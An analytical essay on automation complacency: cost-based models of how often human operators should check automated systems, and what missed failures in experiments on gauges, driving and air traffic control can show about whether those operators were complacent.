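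Even with recorded readings, it is hard to set a standard for how often an operator should look. Real readings contain a little noise at almost every frequency, so the investigator has to choose the frequency above which to treat variation as noise, and the standard depends on that choice. If one analyst puts the bandwidth of a gauge at 0.05 hertz and another at 0.1, the first standard requires a look every 10 seconds and the second every 5. An operator who followed the first standard perfectly would miss 60% of 4-second faults, and one who followed the second would miss 20%. An operator who looked every 7 seconds would be checking too often by the first standard and too rarely by the second. Some displays, such as a light that is green while a system works and red when it fails, have no smooth variation to analyse, so no bandwidth figure makes sense for them.

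When an autopilot is holding 2,000 feet, the altimeter hardly moves. If the pilot ignores wobbles too small to matter, the reading is constant and has a bandwidth of zero, so the theorem requires no looks after the first. This fits the idea that reliable automation needs less checking, but it is absurd for the pilot never to look at the altimeter again. Checks could instead be based on the bandwidth the altitude would have in a failure. But that bandwidth is the same whether the autopilot fails once a week or once in 20 years, so it gives no reason to check the more reliable autopilot less often.

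Senders and colleagues were fairly hopeful about applying their models to machines because they thought an operator's situation in a chemical plant or an aeroplane was much easier to measure than most natural situations. They still warned analysts to keep the limitations of the simple theories in mind. Other models do not use bandwidth. In Carbonell's model, as Eisma and colleagues describe it, the operator looks next at the instrument with the highest risk. This risk combines the probability that the reading has passed its limit with the harm that would result. The probability grows with the time since the last look. Unlike the sampling theorem, this model can account for how often the automation fails and how much harm a failure does.

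Because bandwidth is hard to measure, the theorem is less useful for calculating the optimal checking rate. This matters less for Moray and Inagaki's conclusion, which requires only that the optimal interval between checks, however it is determined, is sometimes longer than the time a failure stays visible. An investigator cannot judge whether an operator was complacent solely by comparing the operator's checking rate with a rate calculated from the theorem.

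### Faults that stay on the display

The last premise, that a failure can come and go or do its harm between looks, is false for many faults. A pump may stop and stay stopped, or a warning light may stay on until someone presses a button. An operator who checks every 10 seconds finds such a fault within 10 seconds, and after 5 on average. The pilot who checks every three minutes finds it within three minutes, and after 90 seconds on average. For these faults, a longer interval between checks delays detection but causes no misses.

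A fault discovered late counts as a miss if the operator can no longer do anything about it. The altimeter in a descending aircraft shows the loss of height all the way down, but the visible period ends when the pilot can no longer pull up, and a pilot who looks every three minutes will sometimes be too late. A slow fuel leak might leave an hour to divert, so the same pilot would catch it every time, after losing a minute or two of fuel.

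In the 1993 gauge experiments, failures disappeared after 10 seconds only because the program reset the gauge. If the program had left the pointer off centre until the participant pressed the key, anyone who came back to the gauges and recognised the fault would have caught it, and infrequent looking would have led to slow responses instead of a low detection rate. Because of the reset, people could miss a failure just by looking at the wrong moment, and Moray and Inagaki's argument depends on that possibility.

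The argument is a weak excuse for missing a lasting fault. An operator who checked a gauge every 10 seconds would have had about 60 chances to see a pointer that stayed in the wrong place for 10 minutes. The gaps between checks can explain only the first 10 seconds of the delay. After that, an operator who claims to have checked that often must have either checked less often or looked without noticing.

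## How the conclusion depends on the costs assumed

The sampling theorem bases the rate of looking on how quickly a reading varies and does not include costs. It gives the same rate for a cabin temperature gauge and an oil pressure gauge with the same bandwidth, even though a cold cabin is not dangerous and an engine without oil soon stops. It also leaves out the cost of neglecting other tasks while looking. The optimal rate minimizes total expected cost, so the theorem alone cannot identify it.

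This is an objection to the theorem but not to the idea of an optimal rate, because other writers on checking had included costs. *How Often Supervisor Should Sample* gives a procedure for calculating how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to maximise "a given value or payoff function". Maintenance engineers use a similar approach to decide when to test machines that may have failed unnoticed. In *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, the best schedule minimises the cost of checking plus the expected loss from an undetected failure.

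Moray and Inagaki's conclusion is less obviously true once costs are included. If a missed failure can kill everyone on board and a glance takes a second, the optimal operator should perhaps look often enough to catch every failure.

### A model with two costs

The following illustrative model is not Moray's. Automation fails at random moments, on average λ times a minute, and each failure stays visible for *w* minutes. The operator also checks at random moments, on average *r* times a minute. Each check costs *c* and each missed failure costs *M*. A check made during a failure always reveals it in time for the operator to prevent the harm.

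The unit of cost does not matter, so the simplest choice is to set *c*, the cost of a check, at 1. *M* is then the harm of a miss as a multiple of that cost.

When checks come at random, the chance that none falls within a given stretch of *w* minutes is e<sup>−rw</sup>. That is also the share of failures the operator misses. The expected cost per minute is therefore

*cr* + λ*M*e<sup>−rw</sup>.

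The first term rises as the operator checks more often and the second falls. To find the best rate, consider one additional check. The chance that a failure is visible at that moment is about λ*w*, and the chance that no other check catches the same failure is e<sup>−rw</sup>. The additional check therefore saves λ*Mw*e<sup>−rw</sup> on average, and it is worth making as long as that is more than *c*. At the best rate the two are equal:

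e<sup>−rw</sup> = *c*/(λ*Mw*), which gives *r* = (1/*w*) ln(λ*Mw*/*c*).

An operator who checks at the optimal rate thus misses a share *c*/(λ*Mw*) of the failures. If λ*Mw* is no greater than *c*, even the first check costs at least as much as it saves, and the best policy is never to check.

The table uses a visible period of one minute, a check that costs 1 and a miss that costs 10,000.

| Failure rate | Optimal checks per minute | Share of failures missed | Missed failures, on average |
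|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 minutes | 4.6 | 1% | One per 10,000 minutes |
| One per 1,000 minutes | 2.3 | 10% | One per 10,000 minutes |
| One per 5,000 minutes | 0.7 | 50% | One per 10,000 minutes |
| One per 10,000 minutes | 0 | 100% | One per 10,000 minutes |
| One per 50,000 minutes | 0 | 100% | One per 50,000 minutes |

In the third row, the best possible operator would get a detection score of 50%, which would look like poor monitoring in an experiment. The same operator would score 99% in the first row. The difference comes from the automation, since the operator is equally diligent in both cases.

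The last column is more surprising. As long as any checking is worthwhile, the operator misses λ × *c*/(λ*Mw*) = *c*/(*Mw*) failures a minute, which does not depend on λ. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable, so that it fails once in 1,000 minutes instead of once in 100, the optimal operator still misses one failure in every 10,000 minutes, because checking falls from 4.6 looks a minute to 2.3. Further reliability reduces the number of misses only when failures become rarer than one in 10,000 minutes, at which point the optimal operator no longer checks.

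Raising the cost of a miss tenfold, to 100,000, cuts the share of failures missed to a tenth in the first three rows, where the operator was already checking. The operator now misses 0.1%, 1% and 5% in those rows. In the fourth row, checking becomes worthwhile and the operator misses 10%. In every row, the operator makes about 2.3 more checks a minute than before. If a miss costs a billion and there is one failure per 1,000 minutes, the operator checks almost 14 times a minute and misses one failure in a million.

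In this model the missed share never reaches zero, so Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that an optimal operator can miss a failure holds whatever the costs. Its practical importance, however, varies greatly with them. An operator accused of complacency after missing a failure can credibly claim to have checked at the optimal rate if optimal checking would miss half of all failures. If it would miss only one in a million, the claim could be true but is hard to believe.

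### What a check costs and how well it works

Fourteen looks a minute is about one every four seconds, and nobody could keep that up with as little disruption per look as at one or two a minute. The first few glances fit into natural pauses, but later ones interrupt a radio call or a calculation.

One way to represent this is to let the cost of adding a check rise from 1, when the operator is not checking, to 1 + *r* when the operator is checking *r* times a minute. At one failure per 1,000 minutes and a miss costing 10,000, the best rate drops from 2.3 to 1.4 checks a minute, and the share of failures missed rises from 10% to 24%. Raising the cost of a miss tenfold then cuts that share to about 4%, less than a sixfold reduction, compared with a tenfold reduction when every check costs the same.

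Operators can also miss a failure that is in view when they look. If they notice only half of such failures at each look, this has the same effect in the model as halving the visible period. For one failure per 1,000 minutes, the optimal rate rises to 3.2 looks a minute, and the operator misses 20% of failures instead of 10%. At one failure per 5,000 minutes, the same operator should stop checking. A display that makes failures easy to miss can therefore raise or lower the optimal rate, depending on how rare failures are.

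This calculation assumes that each look is independent of the others. An operator who misreads a dial because of how it is drawn will probably misread it again, and would then miss more than 20%.

### Regular checks

The model is most sensitive to the assumption that checks come at random moments. If the operator instead checks at perfectly even intervals longer than a minute, and the visible period is still exactly one minute, each check covers a different minute, the one just before it, and saves λ*Mw* on average. If that is more than *c*, every check is worth making until the intervals shrink to one minute, when the operator catches every failure and further checks add nothing. If λ*Mw* is less than *c*, no check is worth making.

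The best policy is therefore either to catch every failure or never to look. At one failure per 1,000 minutes, an operator with a perfect sense of time looks once a minute, at a cost of 1 a minute, and misses nothing. For an operator who looks at random moments, checks and misses together cost about 3.3 a minute, and a tenth of the failures are still missed. Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that optimal checking still misses failures holds here only in the trivial case where the best policy is never to look.

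The pilot in the earlier examples looked exactly every three minutes for failures visible for exactly two. That could not be optimal if every check cost the same. A miss cost the airline $1 million and the autopilot failed once in 1,000 hours, so each check saved about $33 on average. If a check costs less than that, the pilot should look every two minutes and catch everything, and if it costs more, the pilot should not look at all. An interval of three minutes can be optimal if each additional look per hour costs more than the last, reaching about $33 at 20 looks an hour.

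Real visible periods also vary. Suppose they average a minute but follow an exponential distribution, in which short periods are common and a few are long. About one failure in ten then lasts only six seconds or less. With regular checks, the best interval follows from

(1 + *x*)e<sup>−x</sup> = 1 − *c*/(λ*Mw*),

where *w* is now the average visible period and *x* is the interval divided by *w*. The equation has no simple solution, but Baker (1990), in *How Often Should a Machine be Inspected?*, solved one of exactly this form for a factory machine and printed a table of answers. They give these results for a miss that costs 10,000 checks:

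| Failure rate | Missed with random checks, one-minute failures | Missed with regular checks, one-minute failures | Missed with regular checks, failures averaging one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 minutes | 1% | 0% | 7% |
| One per 1,000 minutes | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| One per 5,000 minutes | 50% | 0% | 52% |
| One per 20,000 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the length of a failure is unpredictable, an operator with perfect timing can no longer catch everything, because some failures are too short to catch without checking more often than is worthwhile. In the last column, the optimal operator looks every 9 seconds at the highest failure rate, every 32 seconds at the next, and every 101 seconds at one failure per 5,000 minutes. The number of misses was constant in the earlier table, but here better automation reduces it, from about one per 1,400 minutes in the first row to one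 per 9,700 in the third.

People watching machines usually check them at intervals that are neither fully regular nor fully random. The students in Eisma and colleagues' study looked at their dials at irregular intervals. For maintenance, a chapter in *Reliability Modeling, Analysis and Optimization* proposes checking a system whenever another job finishes, because jobs of variable length make a strict timetable impractical. A pilot who looks at the altimeter after each radio call or checklist item follows much the same policy.

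### Faults that stay until somebody finds them

For a lasting fault such as a stopped pump, replace the fixed cost of a miss with a cost *D* for every minute the fault goes unnoticed. If the operator looks every *T* minutes, a fault waits half an interval on average before discovery, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also uses to approximate the best inspection schedule. The expected cost per minute is

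*c*/*T* + λ*DT*/2.

The two terms are equal at the minimum, which gives a best interval of

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*D*)).

Automation that fails a quarter as often needs to be checked only half as often. The operator finds every fault, but late, and the average delay grows as the automation becomes more reliable.

In Baker's example, a machine earns $1,000 a day while it runs and breaks down on average once in 100 days. Only an inspection, which costs $100, shows whether it is still working, and a repair costs $5,000. The square-root formula gives 4.5 days between inspections. Baker's exact answer is 4.66 days, partly because discovering a failure late also postpones the repair bill. If the machine ages and fails twice as often, the best interval shrinks to 3.41 days.

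Small departures from the optimal checking rate make little difference. With the original failure rate, Baker's best interval gives a profit of $906 a day. Inspecting every ten days, less than half as often, gives $894, and inspecting every day gives $845. In the square-root model, misjudging one of the costs by a factor of four doubles or halves the calculated checking rate, which raises the combined cost of checks and delays by only a quarter.

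When checks are very expensive, though, the optimal schedule looks like neglect. Baker raised the price of an inspection to $90,000, as it might be for a factory in orbit, and the best interval became 468 days. The machine works for about 100 days on average, so it then stands idle for about a year before anyone comes, and the inspector finds it broken 99 times in 100. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, worked through the same case and found a profit of under $9 a day. Leung's paper compares quick formulas for the best interval, which go wrong in cases like this. The square-root formula gives 134 days, and by Baker's profit equation, inspecting that often would lose about $148 a day.

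If a researcher sets a deadline for detecting faults, those found later count as misses. Suppose a check costs 1 and an unnoticed fault costs 20 a minute. The best interval between checks is 5 minutes if the automation fails once in 250 minutes, 10 minutes if it fails once in 1,000, and 20 minutes if it fails once in 4,000. With a five-minute deadline, operators who check at these intervals will score 100%, 50% and 25%. The assumed cost of a fault rises at the same rate after five minutes as before, so the low scores reflect the researcher's choice of deadline and the reliability of the automation.

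In the 1993 gauge task, a fault was visible for only ten seconds before the gauge reset. A real overheated engine would not cool down by itself after ten seconds, so as a model of an engine, the reset was closer to a scoring deadline. Anyone who applies the task's detection rates to flying has to decide which of the two kinds of cost a real fault would impose.

### Whose costs

Every formula so far takes *c* and *M* as given, but the people involved in a flight or a chemical plant would assign them different values. This table assumes automation that fails once in 1,000 minutes, with failures visible for a minute and checks at random moments. The costs are invented, and each is a multiple of the cost that the party concerned would assign to one check.

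| Whose costs | Cost of a miss | Optimal checks per minute | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| Employer | 10,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| Operator | 500 | 0 | 100% |

An operator who looks 2.3 times a minute is eutactic by the employer's costs, complacent by the passengers' and sceptical by the operator's own. All three descriptions fit Moray's definition. They differ because each assumes different costs for the same behaviour.

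An airline pilot would be in the same crash as the passengers, so the figure of 500 would be strange for a pilot's own costs. It would be less strange for someone monitoring a pipeline from an office 200 miles away, who would be questioned about a leak but not hurt by it. The cost of a check also depends on whose costs are counted. Each check takes effort from the operator and delays other work the employer wants done, but passengers hardly care whether the crew finish their paperwork on time.

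Employers also influence the operator's costs. If a company disciplines people for late paperwork but seldom asks about monitoring, each check costs the operator more. Giving the operator a third task raises the cost of checking for the company as well. In both cases, the optimal checking rate calculated from the operator's costs falls, and the resulting misses are consistent with eutactic monitoring by that standard.

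The operator's own costs are the relevant ones for explaining why they check as rarely as they do. When deciding how often a safety-critical system needs checking, it makes more sense to add up the costs to everyone affected by the failure and the checking. Otherwise an operator could become eutactic simply by not caring about the passengers. The Moray papers' notion of optimal behaviour requires choosing whose costs to count, and an investigator who calls an operator eutactic or complacent should state that choice.

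Safety rules often set a limit on risk instead of putting a price on a death. Nakagawa (1980) looked for a policy of checking a standby electric generator often enough to keep the probability that it has failed below a fixed bound, which doesn't require knowing what a blackout costs. If such a generator fails on average once in 1,000 days and the bound is 1%, somebody has to test it about every ten days.

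The 1% bound still implies a cost for undetected failures, however. By the square-root formula, a ten-day interval would be optimal only if each day with an undetected dead generator cost as much as 20 tests. For a generator that fails once in 10,000 days, the same bound permits a test every 100 days, which would be optimal only if a dead day cost as much as two tests. The implied cost of a dead day is therefore a tenth of what it was, even though the hospital or factory that relies on the generator has not changed.

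In the random-check model, treating every miss as a fixed number of times worse than a check is equivalent to limiting how often failures are missed. For example, if a failure stays visible for one minute, a limit of at most one missed failure per 10,000 minutes leads to the same checking as treating a miss as 10,000 times worse than a check. A regulator could announce that limit and leave others to debate the ratio it implies.

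Even with a limit or a price set, the failure rate is still needed, and it is rarely known for new or highly reliable automation. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule for this case, which makes the worst expected cost as small as possible. An operator who follows it will generally check at a different rate from one who knows the true failure rate, though both are arguably doing the best they can.

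### Working backwards from the checking rate

The formula for the optimal rate also runs in reverse. If an operator checks *r* times a minute, the cost ratio that would make this rate optimal is

*M*/*c* = e<sup>rw</sup>/(λ*w*).

For one failure per 1,000 minutes, each visible for a minute, it gives the following ratios.

| Checks per minute | Cost of a miss, in checks, that makes this rate optimal |
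|---|---|
| 0 | Anything up to 1,000 |
| 0.1 | About 1,100 |
| 1 | About 2,700 |
| 2.3 | About 10,000 |
| 5 | About 148,000 |
| 10 | About 22 million |

Every checking rate in the left-hand column is eutactic for some cost ratio on the right. For an operator who checked once in ten minutes, that rate was optimal if a miss is about 1,100 times as costly as a check. If a miss is 2,700 times as costly, the operator should have checked ten times as often. At the low end of the table, a modest disagreement over costs is therefore enough to change whether an operator's monitoring is judged eutactic or grossly complacent.

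If the analyst may choose the costs after seeing how often the operator looked, no observation could show that the operator was not eutactic. This serious problem affects the labels "complacent" and "sceptical" equally. For example, an accuser who is free to choose the costs can always find a ratio that makes the operator's rate too low. The definition of "eutactic" is neither true nor false, so the claim to test is that a particular person met it.

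The reverse formula does place some limits on what the analyst can claim. The autopilot in the earlier example fails once in 1,000 hours, each failure is visible for two minutes, and each miss costs $1 million. Suppose the pilot looks at random moments, on average once every three minutes. That rate is optimal only if a look costs about $17. If a look takes two seconds, the pilot's time would have to be worth about $31,000 an hour. At a more believable $1 a look, the pilot should look about every 34 seconds and would miss 3% of failures instead of 51%. The analyst can still defend the three-minute rate, but has to explain what other work made the pilot's time so valuable.

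In stricter versions of the model, checks are regular, each check has the same cost and the visible period is fixed. The optimal policy is then either never to look or to look exactly once per visible period, whatever the cost ratio. Almost every real operator would be suboptimal under these versions, which is probably a reason to doubt them.

Comparing conditions with the same costs can also test whether operators check optimally, without assuming what those costs are. In the random-check model, the share of failures missed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. In the first 1993 experiment, the low-reliability subgroup had 3.5 times as many automation failures as the high-reliability subgroup. Given that operators missed about two-thirds of failures overall, optimal operators would have missed almost all failures in the high-reliability condition and about a third in the low-reliability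 condition. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two conditions.

The lack of a difference between the subgroups is weak evidence that the participants monitored suboptimally, because the subgroups were small and the participants may never have learned how often the routine failed. Whether it counts as evidence at all depends on the model. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, the best strategy is the same at every level of reliability, so optimal operators would also show no difference.

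Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, avoided the problem by fixing the costs in advance. Their subjects had to predict a randomly wandering signal and decided for themselves when to take the next sample. The score combined a penalty for sampling with the average squared error of the prediction, so the experimenters could calculate the best strategy exactly. Subjects consistently avoided long intervals between samples, even when a long interval was optimal, which made them sceptical in Moray's terms.

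Sheridan and Rouse then worked backwards, much as in the formula above. For each subject, they looked for the input signal properties under which the subject's behaviour would have been closest to optimal, and compared them with the signal's real properties. The difference measured how far the subject was from the optimum. Because the experimenters had set the real values themselves, they could not adjust them afterwards to make a subject look better or worse.

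The method attributes the error to the subject's picture of the signal, but the same behaviour might come from a subject who gave errors more weight than the scoring did. As with the pilot whose two errors cancelled, the checking rate alone does not show whether an operator thinks failures are ten times rarer than they are or a tenth as harmful as they are. To find out, an investigator needs separate evidence of the operator's beliefs, for example by asking before a failure happens how often the operator expects one.

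## What a missed failure can and cannot show

An accident investigator often knows that the automation failed and that nobody noticed in time, but seldom knows what the operator expected of the automation or how often the operator looked at it. Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure cannot prove complacency, because an operator who checks at the optimal rate also misses some failures. A miss still gives the investigator more reason to suspect complacency, because an operator who checks too rarely is more likely to miss a failure.

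### One miss

How strongly a missed failure suggests complacency depends on how much more often complacent operators miss failures than eutactic operators, who check at the optimal rate. Suppose eutactic operators miss half of all failures and complacent ones miss 80%. If 100 operators of each kind each face one failure, on average 50 eutactic and 80 complacent operators will miss it. An investigator who initially thought an operator equally likely to be complacent or eutactic should therefore put the chance of complacency at 80 in 130, or 62%, after a miss.

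The miss multiplied the odds of complacency by 80/50, or 1.6, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. The same ratio applies whatever the starting odds. If the investigator had good reason to think that only one operator in ten was complacent, the same miss would raise the probability of complacency from 10% to 15%.

A catch would be more informative than a miss. Of the same 200 operators, 20 complacent and 50 eutactic ones catch the failure, so a catch lowers the chance that an operator is complacent from 50% to 29%. Anyone who counts misses against operators but gives no credit for catches ignores the stronger evidence.

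The 80% figure is arbitrary because Moray's complacent category includes everyone from the pilot who checks slightly too rarely to the one who never looks. A pilot who never looks misses every failure, twice as many as an optimal operator who misses half. So if the operator in this example is initially as likely to be complacent as optimal, a single miss cannot raise the probability of complacency above 67%.

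A missed failure is stronger evidence of too little checking when optimal checking would catch nearly everything. In the cost model with checks at random moments, if an optimal operator misses 1% of failures, one who checks half as often misses 10%. The table compares an optimal operator with one who checks half as often, assuming at the start that each is equally likely.

| Share the optimal operator misses | Share missed at half that checking rate | Chance of complacency after one miss |
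|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 59% |
| 10% | 32% | 76% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

With the same costs in every row, the top row describes the most reliable automation and the bottom row the least reliable. Moray and Inagaki's argument therefore gives the most protection to people who supervise machines that hardly ever fail.

### Many misses

Suppose that twenty operators each face one failure independently, and all of them miss it. If they check at the optimal rate and so miss half of all failures, the chance of this is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If they are complacent and miss 80%, the chance is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Twenty misses are unlikely either way, but about 12,000 times more likely if the operators are complacent. An investigator who initially considered the two explanations equally likely should be nearly certain that the operators were not checking optimally.

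The calculation fails if the misses share a cause. Twenty pilots who overlook the same badly placed gauge are closer to one observation than to twenty. It also fails if the sample was selected for misses. Suppose forty pilots meet the same failure, all check at the optimal rate, and half of them miss it. The accident file then holds twenty misses and no catches, because pilots who caught the failure had no accident. A reader who forgets the other twenty pilots would put the chance of twenty misses out of twenty at about one in a million, even though the file could only contain misses.

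An experimenter avoids this problem by causing the failures and counting everyone who faced one. The count must still be compared with the share of failures that good operators would miss. The 1992 Navy report that first described the gauge experiment also included an experiment without this comparison, in which 24 young adults did the same three tasks. In three of the four groups, a computer took over one task for ten minutes at a time while participants did the other two by hand. Now and then the automation malfunctioned slightly. The tracking target drifted, the gauge routine responded late, or the fuel routine was slow to switch off a pump.

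Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to note these deviations and report them afterwards. Participants reported 50% of the deviations in the tracking task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. The researchers judged supervision adequate for tracking and gauges and less so for fuel. In the gauge experiment that followed, they took a detection rate of 33% as a sign of complacency.

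The two measures differ because participants in the first experiment reported from memory and could have noticed a deviation and then forgotten it. The researchers also meant the deviations only as a rough check that people were supervising at all. Even so, they judged 40% adequate in one experiment and 33% complacent in the next, without first stating in either how much a good supervisor would catch.

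### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman gave each participant only one failure to find. A single catch or miss shows very little about that person, so the share of the group that caught the failure is more useful. About half of the participants who watched the automated system while doing other tasks caught it.

A group of eutactic people would produce this result if optimal checking missed half of such failures, but the result would be strong evidence of complacency if optimal checking missed one in ten. Molloy and Parasuraman called the monitoring inefficient, which is true compared with catching every failure.

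The timing of the misses is more informative than their number. The fall in detection from the first ten minutes to the last ten looks like a departure from optimal checking, because an operator who knows the failure rate, and whose costs stay the same, has no reason to check less as the session goes on.

A participant who has never seen the system fail has to guess the failure rate, and should lower that guess with each minute that passes without a failure. Suppose a participant initially expects one failure in ten minutes and gives that guess as much weight as ten minutes of experience. After five minutes without a failure, the estimate falls to one in 15 minutes, and after 25 it falls to one in 35. In the random-check model, the share of failures missed is inversely proportional to the failure rate the participant assumes, so someone who would miss 25% of failures at minute 5 would miss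 58% at minute 25. Sensible learning from experience can therefore produce the same decline in detection as fading attention.

Participants who had only the complex task caught the failure equally often in both periods. This fits the learning explanation, because someone with nothing else to do gives up little by looking and can keep looking even after deciding that failures are rare. The explanation fits the simple task less well, because detection also fell there even though participants presumably gave up little by looking. Vigilance research often finds that detection declines over a long, dull watch, and fading attention seems the more natural explanation for that decline.

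Such studies can also show whether misses are related to something else about the person. If everyone followed the same checking policy and some missed a failure only through bad timing, they should trust the automation as much as those who caught it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, instead found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively. Bad luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't show whether the trusting participants were complacent or the distrustful ones were sceptical.

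### Drivers who did not take over

Evidence of complacency also comes from cars. In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system*, de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) put twenty people in a driving simulator, where each drove a normal car and also rode in one controlled by an automated highway system. The automated car either followed another car by one second or a quarter of a second, or led a platoon, a group of cars travelling close together. In one ride the system failed, and the driver had to take over speed control to avoid coming within 0.1 metres of the vehicle in front.

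Half the drivers took over. De Waard and colleagues concluded that the result supports the idea that automated highways, like any automation, are susceptible to complacency. That depends on what proportion of optimal drivers would have failed to respond. The table gives the chance that ten or more of twenty independent drivers would fail to respond, for four possible values of that proportion.

| Share of optimal drivers who would fail to respond | Chance that at least 10 of 20 do |
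|---|---|
| 50% | 59% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 10% | About 1 in 140,000 |

The true share was probably near the bottom of the table. Both the drivers' ratings and their physiological measurements showed that automated driving took less effort than driving by hand. Unless drivers were busy with another task, glancing at the road took very little effort. An optimal driver would seem to have little reason to leave long gaps between glances, so half is too many to attribute to bad timing.

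The ten drivers may have seen the gap closing and done nothing, so their failure to respond does not show that they were checking too rarely. De Waard's Dutch lecture slides, *Automatisch rijden* ("Automated driving"), list these drivers as "No response: 50%", which does not distinguish a driver who never noticed from one who noticed and waited for the system to brake. Participants rated the emergency the riskiest condition, so at least some of them knew that something had gone wrong. However, they gave the ratings after the rides, and the drivers who took over may account for the high figure.

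A driver who sees the gap to the car ahead closing and trusts the system to deal with it is relying on the system too much. That driver is complacent by Wiener's definition but may be eutactic by Moray's, which concerns only how often people look. Moray and Inagaki's argument does not excuse this driver, because it explains only failures that nobody saw in time.

### The 1993 gauges again

The main group in the 1993 gauge experiment missed 67% of automation failures. Anyone who defends those participants as optimal checkers has to explain both constant conditions with the same costs.

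Suppose optimal checking explains a miss rate of 67% in the high-reliability condition, where the automation failed to detect two of every sixteen malfunctions, or about 12%. In the low-reliability condition, it failed to detect seven of every sixteen, or about 44%. That is 3.5 times as many, so the cost model predicts that optimal operators would miss 67/3.5, or 19%, of them. The predicted gap between the conditions is even wider if 67% is the average of the two subgroups, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

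Under the same model, optimal operators in the two subgroups would have let the same number of faults through every ten minutes. But if both subgroups really missed 67%, people with the more reliable automation let through 1.3 faults every ten minutes and people with the less reliable automation let through 4.7.

The variable group, whose automation alternated between the two levels, adds a third comparison. The next table uses the share of failures each group missed to calculate how often its members must have looked, and then the costs that would make this rate optimal. The calculation assumes that participants looked at random moments and recognised every fault they looked at. It applies the 67% figure to both constant subgroups and uses the variable group's average failure rate.

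| Group | Failures per 10 minutes | Missed | Implied looks per minute | Cost of a miss, in looks, that makes this optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 | 67% | 2.4 | 45 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 | 67% | 2.4 | 13 |
| Variable | 4.5 on average | 18% | 10.3 | 74 |

All three groups watched the same display with the same instructions, so one group had no obvious reason to weigh a miss nearly six times as heavily as another. By this model, at least one group was not checking optimally.

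The table alone does not show which one. If a miss was worth 74 looks, the variable group was eutactic and the constant subgroups were complacent, since they should have missed only 41% and 12% of failures. If a miss was worth only 13 looks, the low-reliability subgroup was eutactic and the other two were sceptical, since they had no reason to look at the gauges at all. Performance on the other tasks favours the first reading. If looking had interfered much with those tasks, the variable group, which looked four times as often, should have done worse at tracking and fuel management, but it did just as well. The two scores may have been too crude to detect a small loss, but they would probably have shown a large one.

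#### Replies on behalf of the participants

A defender of the participants can answer that the experiment was too small to find the predicted difference. If its 24 participants split evenly, each constant subgroup had six people. The chance that groups this small would reveal a gap depends on how much scores varied within them. With a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an ordinary significance test would detect a true gap of 48 points about 85% of the time. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it would do so a little less than half the time. Low power is therefore a reasonable reply only if participants varied enormously. It also doesn't explain the difference between the constant and variable groups, which was significant.

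A study by May and colleagues, also from 1993, gives the cost model better support. They varied the automation's reliability and found that people caught more failures when it was less reliable, as optimal operators should. Even at low reliability, people caught fewer faults than when monitoring by hand. The model also predicts this, since a person working by hand has to catch every fault and so faces a higher rate of them.

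Participants may also have been unable to tell how often the automation failed, because the gauge reset itself when someone missed a failure. They therefore learned about the failure rate mainly from the failures they caught, so the more they missed, the more reliable the automation seemed.

An operator who estimates the failure rate only from the failures they catch can end up not checking at all, even with good intentions. Suppose that optimal checking, based on the true failure rate, would miss 30% of failures. The operator counts only the other 70%, so the automation seems more reliable than it is. Using that estimate in the formula for optimal checking, the operator checks less and misses 43%. The next estimate counts only the remaining 57%, and the operator misses 53%. The share missed then rises to 63% and 81%, after which checking no longer seems worthwhile. If optimal checking would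 miss only 10%, the share missed settles almost at once at about 11%. The operator eventually stops checking only if the optimal miss share is above 25%.

An operator in this spiral is behaving sensibly given what they have seen, but is still checking far too rarely for the task. But using the spiral to defend the 1993 participants makes the prediction worse, because it widens the predicted gap between the subgroups. The low-reliability subgroup would begin at 19% and settle at about 26%, while the high-reliability subgroup would begin at 67% and soon stop looking altogether.

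The best way to account for the missing difference is to replace the cost model with Bagheri and Jamieson's, in which the best division of attention is the same at every level of reliability. But under that model, optimal operators in both groups would have caught the same share of failures, and the variable group caught 82% while the constant group caught 33%. To defend the constant group's monitoring as optimal, one would have to show that the variable group looked too often, and that this had a drawback that did not appear in the tracking or fuel scores.

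The variable group had an extra reason to look at the gauges, which could also show whether the automation was in a more or less reliable period. An operator who thinks the failure rate may change should look somewhat more often to get that information. But this probably does not justify looking four times as often. The constant group also had some reason to check for changes, because it did not know in advance that its automation's reliability would stay the same.

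All of this is based on detection scores, and the looks per minute in the table are inferred from them. Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated the experiment and compared where people looked against a norm.

### Where the controllers looked

Counting how often an operator looks can be far more informative than observing a miss. In the earlier example, an optimal operator missed 50% of failures and a complacent one missed 80%. If each failure stays visible for a minute and the operators check at random moments, the optimal operator looks about 42 times an hour and the complacent one about 13 times. A complacent operator is then about 70,000 times as likely as an optimal one to look exactly 15 times in an hour, but only 1.6 times as likely to miss a given failure. Looks can also be counted when nothing has failed.

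Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* reports an experiment that recorded both a missed event and eye movements. Experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers worked in a simulation of a future system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An automated aid helped them find conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. The aid was imperfect, so a controller who wanted to be sure of finding every conflict also had to look at the aircraft on the radar display.

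*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that the controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less when they had the aid than when they worked without it. Detection scores could not have revealed this, because a controller can also miss a conflict while looking as often as ever, through bad timing or by failing to take in what was on the screen. The eye movements make those explanations less likely for these controllers and make it plausible that they missed conflicts because the aid had drawn their attention away from the radar. An eye tracker can show that someone did not look at two converging aircraft, but not whether someone who did look understood what they were seeing.

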